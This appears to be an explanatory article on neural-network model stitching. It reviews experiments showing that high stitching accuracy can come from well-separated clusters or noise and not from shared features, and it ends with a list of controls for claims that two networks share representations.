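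Balogh and Jelasity blame the abnormal internal states mentioned earlier. The detector that found them was trained first to classify a layer's normal responses to CIFAR-10 images, then to distinguish those from the layer's responses to a large collection of unrelated images. With task loss matching, abnormal states appeared even when some blocks were stitched to themselves, although the joining layer initially left its input unchanged. With direct matching, the joined network was accurate only when its states were normal.

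Direct matching is therefore the better default for convolutional networks, but it isn't a general solution. In small transformers, it identified the corresponding block in another network only 11.85% of the time when judged by accuracy, and 25.19% when judged by distance. With 12 blocks, random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

Balogh and Jelasity still consider task loss matching useful for showing that two layers are *not* similar, because it is a lenient test of similarity. Smith and colleagues object that a stitch may fail only because training did not find a good map. A failure is more convincing if the same training succeeds in stitching the receiver to itself.

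### Stitching colours, birdsong and noise

Smith and colleagues built networks that they knew used different information. The receiver was trained to recognise handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so colour could not help it. One of the senders was trained only on plain patches of colour. They trained and tested the joining layer on digits whose background colour always corresponded to the digit. When joined before the first block, the network classified 99.9% of the images correctly, compared with 97.8% for the complete receiver on the same images. By the usual standard, this colour-only network would count as fully compatible with a network that used only shapes.

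One possible explanation was that the shapes of the digits in the images had passed through the colour network to the receiver. To test this, Smith and colleagues joined colour networks to receivers trained on grey digits, then trained and tested the joining layer on plain colour patches without digits. The task was to name the colour, with each of the receiver's ten digit outputs standing for one colour. Accuracy was 100% at every join. An untrained sender also reached 100%.

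In another test, they stitched a digit network to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that the correct answer for a picture of a 7 was "8". When stitched at later layers, the joined network learned the shifted labels as well as the original had learned the real ones. If successful stitching meant shared content, the network's representation of a 7 would have the same content as its representation of an 8.

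They then replaced the sender with clustered noise. For each class, they drew a random list of numbers of the same size as the responses that the joining layer expects, and made thousands of slightly different copies. There was no image and no first network. They stitched this noise to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using 1,000 clusters for its 1,000 classes. They also joined an ImageNet network to one trained to recognise ten kinds of birdsong from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. The table gives the accuracy for each join:

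| Joined before | Noise to ImageNet network | ImageNet network to birdsong network |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 4.77% | 15.40% |
| Block 2 | 4.11% | 19.00% |
| Block 3 | 96.59% | 25.00% |
| Block 4 | 100% | 46.20% |
| Block 5 | 100% | 75.60% |
| Final layer | 100% | 88.40% |
| Receiver on its own task | 76.13% | 77.98% |

The 96.59% is the share of new noise samples that the joined network assigned to the right cluster, using the ImageNet outputs as cluster numbers. It does not measure accuracy on photographs. In the other column, the birdsong network's last layers sorted photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The receivers' own scores come from different, harder tasks, so the joined networks did not become better at recognising photographs or birdsong.

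Stitching usually tests the joined network on the receiver's own task. This is not possible with noise, which limits what the noise experiment can show. The experiment does show that high accuracy after stitching can come from something other than shared information. The first colour experiment was closer to the usual test and supports the same conclusion, although some information about shape may have leaked through.

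### Why three clusters can go anywhere

The explanation that Smith and colleagues favour is that stitching works when the sender's responses form well-separated clusters, whatever those clusters stand for. A small case shows why. Suppose a sender has two units and its responses to three colours centre on

red = (0, 0), green = (1, 0), blue = (0, 1).

The receiver's responses to the digits 0, 1 and 2 centre on (5, 5), (1, 4) and (3, −2). To send red to 0, green to 1 and blue to 2, we need T(x) = Mx + b with

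```
M = -4  -2      b = 5
    -1  -7          5
```

Red maps to b, which is (5, 5). Adding the first column of M to b gives (1, 4) for green, and adding the second column instead gives (3, −2) for blue. Nearby points also land near the right centre. A slightly different green at (1.1, −0.1) maps to (0.8, 4.6), which is still much closer to the centre for 1 than to the other two.

This calculation doesn't depend on what the clusters mean. We could send red to 2 and blue to 0 by choosing different numbers, which is how a stitched network can learn shifted labels. An affine map in two dimensions can send any three points to any other three, as long as the original points don't lie on a line. With n units it can do the same for n + 1 points in general position, so 64 units are more than enough for ten classes.

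A convolutional joining layer has less freedom, because it must use the same M and b at every position. But its task is also easier, because its outputs don't have to match particular points. The receiver stays fixed, and T only has to learn to produce responses that the receiver's later layers assign to the right class.

Spreading out the clusters should therefore make stitching harder, and it did. In a digit network joined before the third block, doubling the radius of the noise from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 96.0%. The drop is small, but it runs from above the network's own accuracy of 98% to below it, so the amount of noise alone determined whether the "sender" passed the test.

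Clustering also explains why an untrained sender can succeed. Random filters keep different colours apart, and a linear classifier could identify the colours perfectly from the responses of an untrained ResNet-18 at every depth. On grey digits, the classifier's accuracy was 97.9% at the earliest depth and 82.9% at the last. An untrained sender is therefore a harder baseline to beat on easy images than on hard ones.

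For the same reason, success near the output is the least informative. A good classifier has already separated its classes there, so almost any two good classifiers will stitch together. Success in early layers is harder to explain by clusters of classes, and stitching in the noise failed before the first two blocks of the ImageNet network. However, Smith and colleagues trained each of those joining layers for only 20 passes without adjusting the settings, and suspect longer training might have worked there too.

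### Testing what each network ignores

Direct matching prevents many abnormal states, but it can still miss that two networks use different features. Suppose colour c and shape s each have the value 1 or −1, and the sender responds to colour while the receiver responds to shape. If c = s in every training image, T(c) = c reproduces the receiver's responses perfectly, and direct matching finds no difference.

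Now keep the colour of each image but randomise its shape. The sender's responses stay the same, while the receiver's now agree with them only half the time. The best slope for T is

E[cs] / E[c²] = 0,

so T gives 0 for every image and the joined network fails. The changed images reveal the difference because they vary something that the sender ignores and the receiver doesn't.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, make such images without having to know which cues matter. For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the new image x′ satisfies

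‖f_{≤i}(x′) − f_{≤i}(x)‖ / ‖f_{≤i}(x)‖ ≤ ρ,

where ρ is a small tolerance. To the sender, x and x′ are then nearly identical. They train T on the new images, using the receiver's responses to those images as the target, and test the joined network on ordinary ones. If the receiver also treats x′ like x, T learns the usual translation. If it doesn't, the targets are wrong and T performs poorly.

They stitched four senders to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10: the receiver itself, a copy with a different random start, a network trained mostly without labels, and a network that relied on a coloured pixel added to reveal the class. Ordinary stitching found high similarity in the deep layers for all four, even with direct matching. With the new images, similarity fell faster the more the sender differed from the receiver, and for the pixel network it soon reached chance.

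Athanasiadis and colleagues also marked the images used for stitching with pixels whose colour indicated the class. Ordinary joining layers learned to use these pixels, although neither network had seen such pixels before. With the new images, this problem often almost disappeared.

As a check, they trained T on the new images but with the correct labels instead of the receiver's responses. The results resembled those of ordinary stitching. The images had therefore kept the information the sender needs, so damage to the images did not cause the low similarity in the main test.

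The test may still be too strict for some purposes. The images start as noise, and many ordinary networks confuse noise with photographs, each in its own way. Two lamp detectors could agree on every photograph and still fail the test because they disagree about images that started as noise. Networks trained to resist tiny changes were more similar to one another than any other combination of networks, which fits this concern. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that none of these methods can be checked against an agreed true value of similarity.

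### Matching the final features

Another approach changes where the responses have to match. In *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched large vision transformers trained on different data and with different goals, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2. Matching responses directly at the join made them almost identical to the receiver's, but the features at the end of the network could still differ considerably, especially after an early join. Later layers can magnify a small error. An error of 0.001 that grew by a quarter at each of 22 layers would end at about 0.14.

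They therefore trained the joining layer to reproduce the receiver's final features. This also needs no labels, and it kept the error at the join about as low as direct matching did. For DINOv2 joined to SigLIP2 after the second of 24 layers, accuracy on satellite photographs was 51.4%, compared with 49.4% for direct matching and 25.1% for task loss matching. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested a compromise that matches the receiver's responses at every layer from the join to the next-to-last.

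As a control that any stitching study could use, Mai and colleagues inserted the same joining layer into each model on its own and trained it in the same way. With this layer placed after layer 22, the two self-stitched models scored 69.9% and 68.9% on the satellite photographs, while the two stitched combinations scored 71.8% and 72.2%. The extra trainable layer alone therefore does not explain the gain.

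This result doesn't show that the two models have the same features. If they did, joining them should do no better than joining each to itself. Mai and colleagues interpret the gain as a combination of different strengths, which means that models can stitch well partly because they differ. The result also depended a good deal on the joining layer, which was nonlinear. With a linear layer, the early join from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 reached only 26.1% after the full two-stage training, compared with 51.7% with the nonlinear one.

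### Controls for a stitching claim

Anyone who claims that two convolutional networks share features because they stitch together should be able to provide the following:

1. **The task and the images.** Score the joined network on the receiver's own task, with new photographs, and give the complete receiver's accuracy on the same photographs.
2. **A self-stitch.** Insert the same joining layer into the receiver alone. In one of Smith and colleagues' digit networks, this raised accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%, so a stitched network that gains as much has shown nothing about its sender.
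3. **Senders without the content.** Repeat the test with an untrained sender, with clustered noise and with shifted labels. If they do as well as the trained sender, accuracy at that join cannot support the claim.
4. **Normal internal states.** Start from direct matching and report the remaining error. After any training on the task loss, check whether a detector can tell the translated responses from the receiver's own.
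5. **Other layers.** Join the sender at several depths. The corresponding layer should match better than distant ones.
6. **Separated cues.** Train the joining layer on images that the sender cannot tell apart but the receiver might, or test it on images in which cues such as colour and shape disagree.
7. **The weights of the joining layer.** For a claim about individual filters, multiply each weight in M by the standard deviation of the sender's filter, so that filters with large responses don't look unimportant. One dominant value in a row supports a pair of filters. Fifty similar values mean that the receiver's filter corresponds to a mixture, and the claim should name the mixture instead. A dominant pair should then also correlate strongly on new images, and more strongly than the best pairs from untrained networks.
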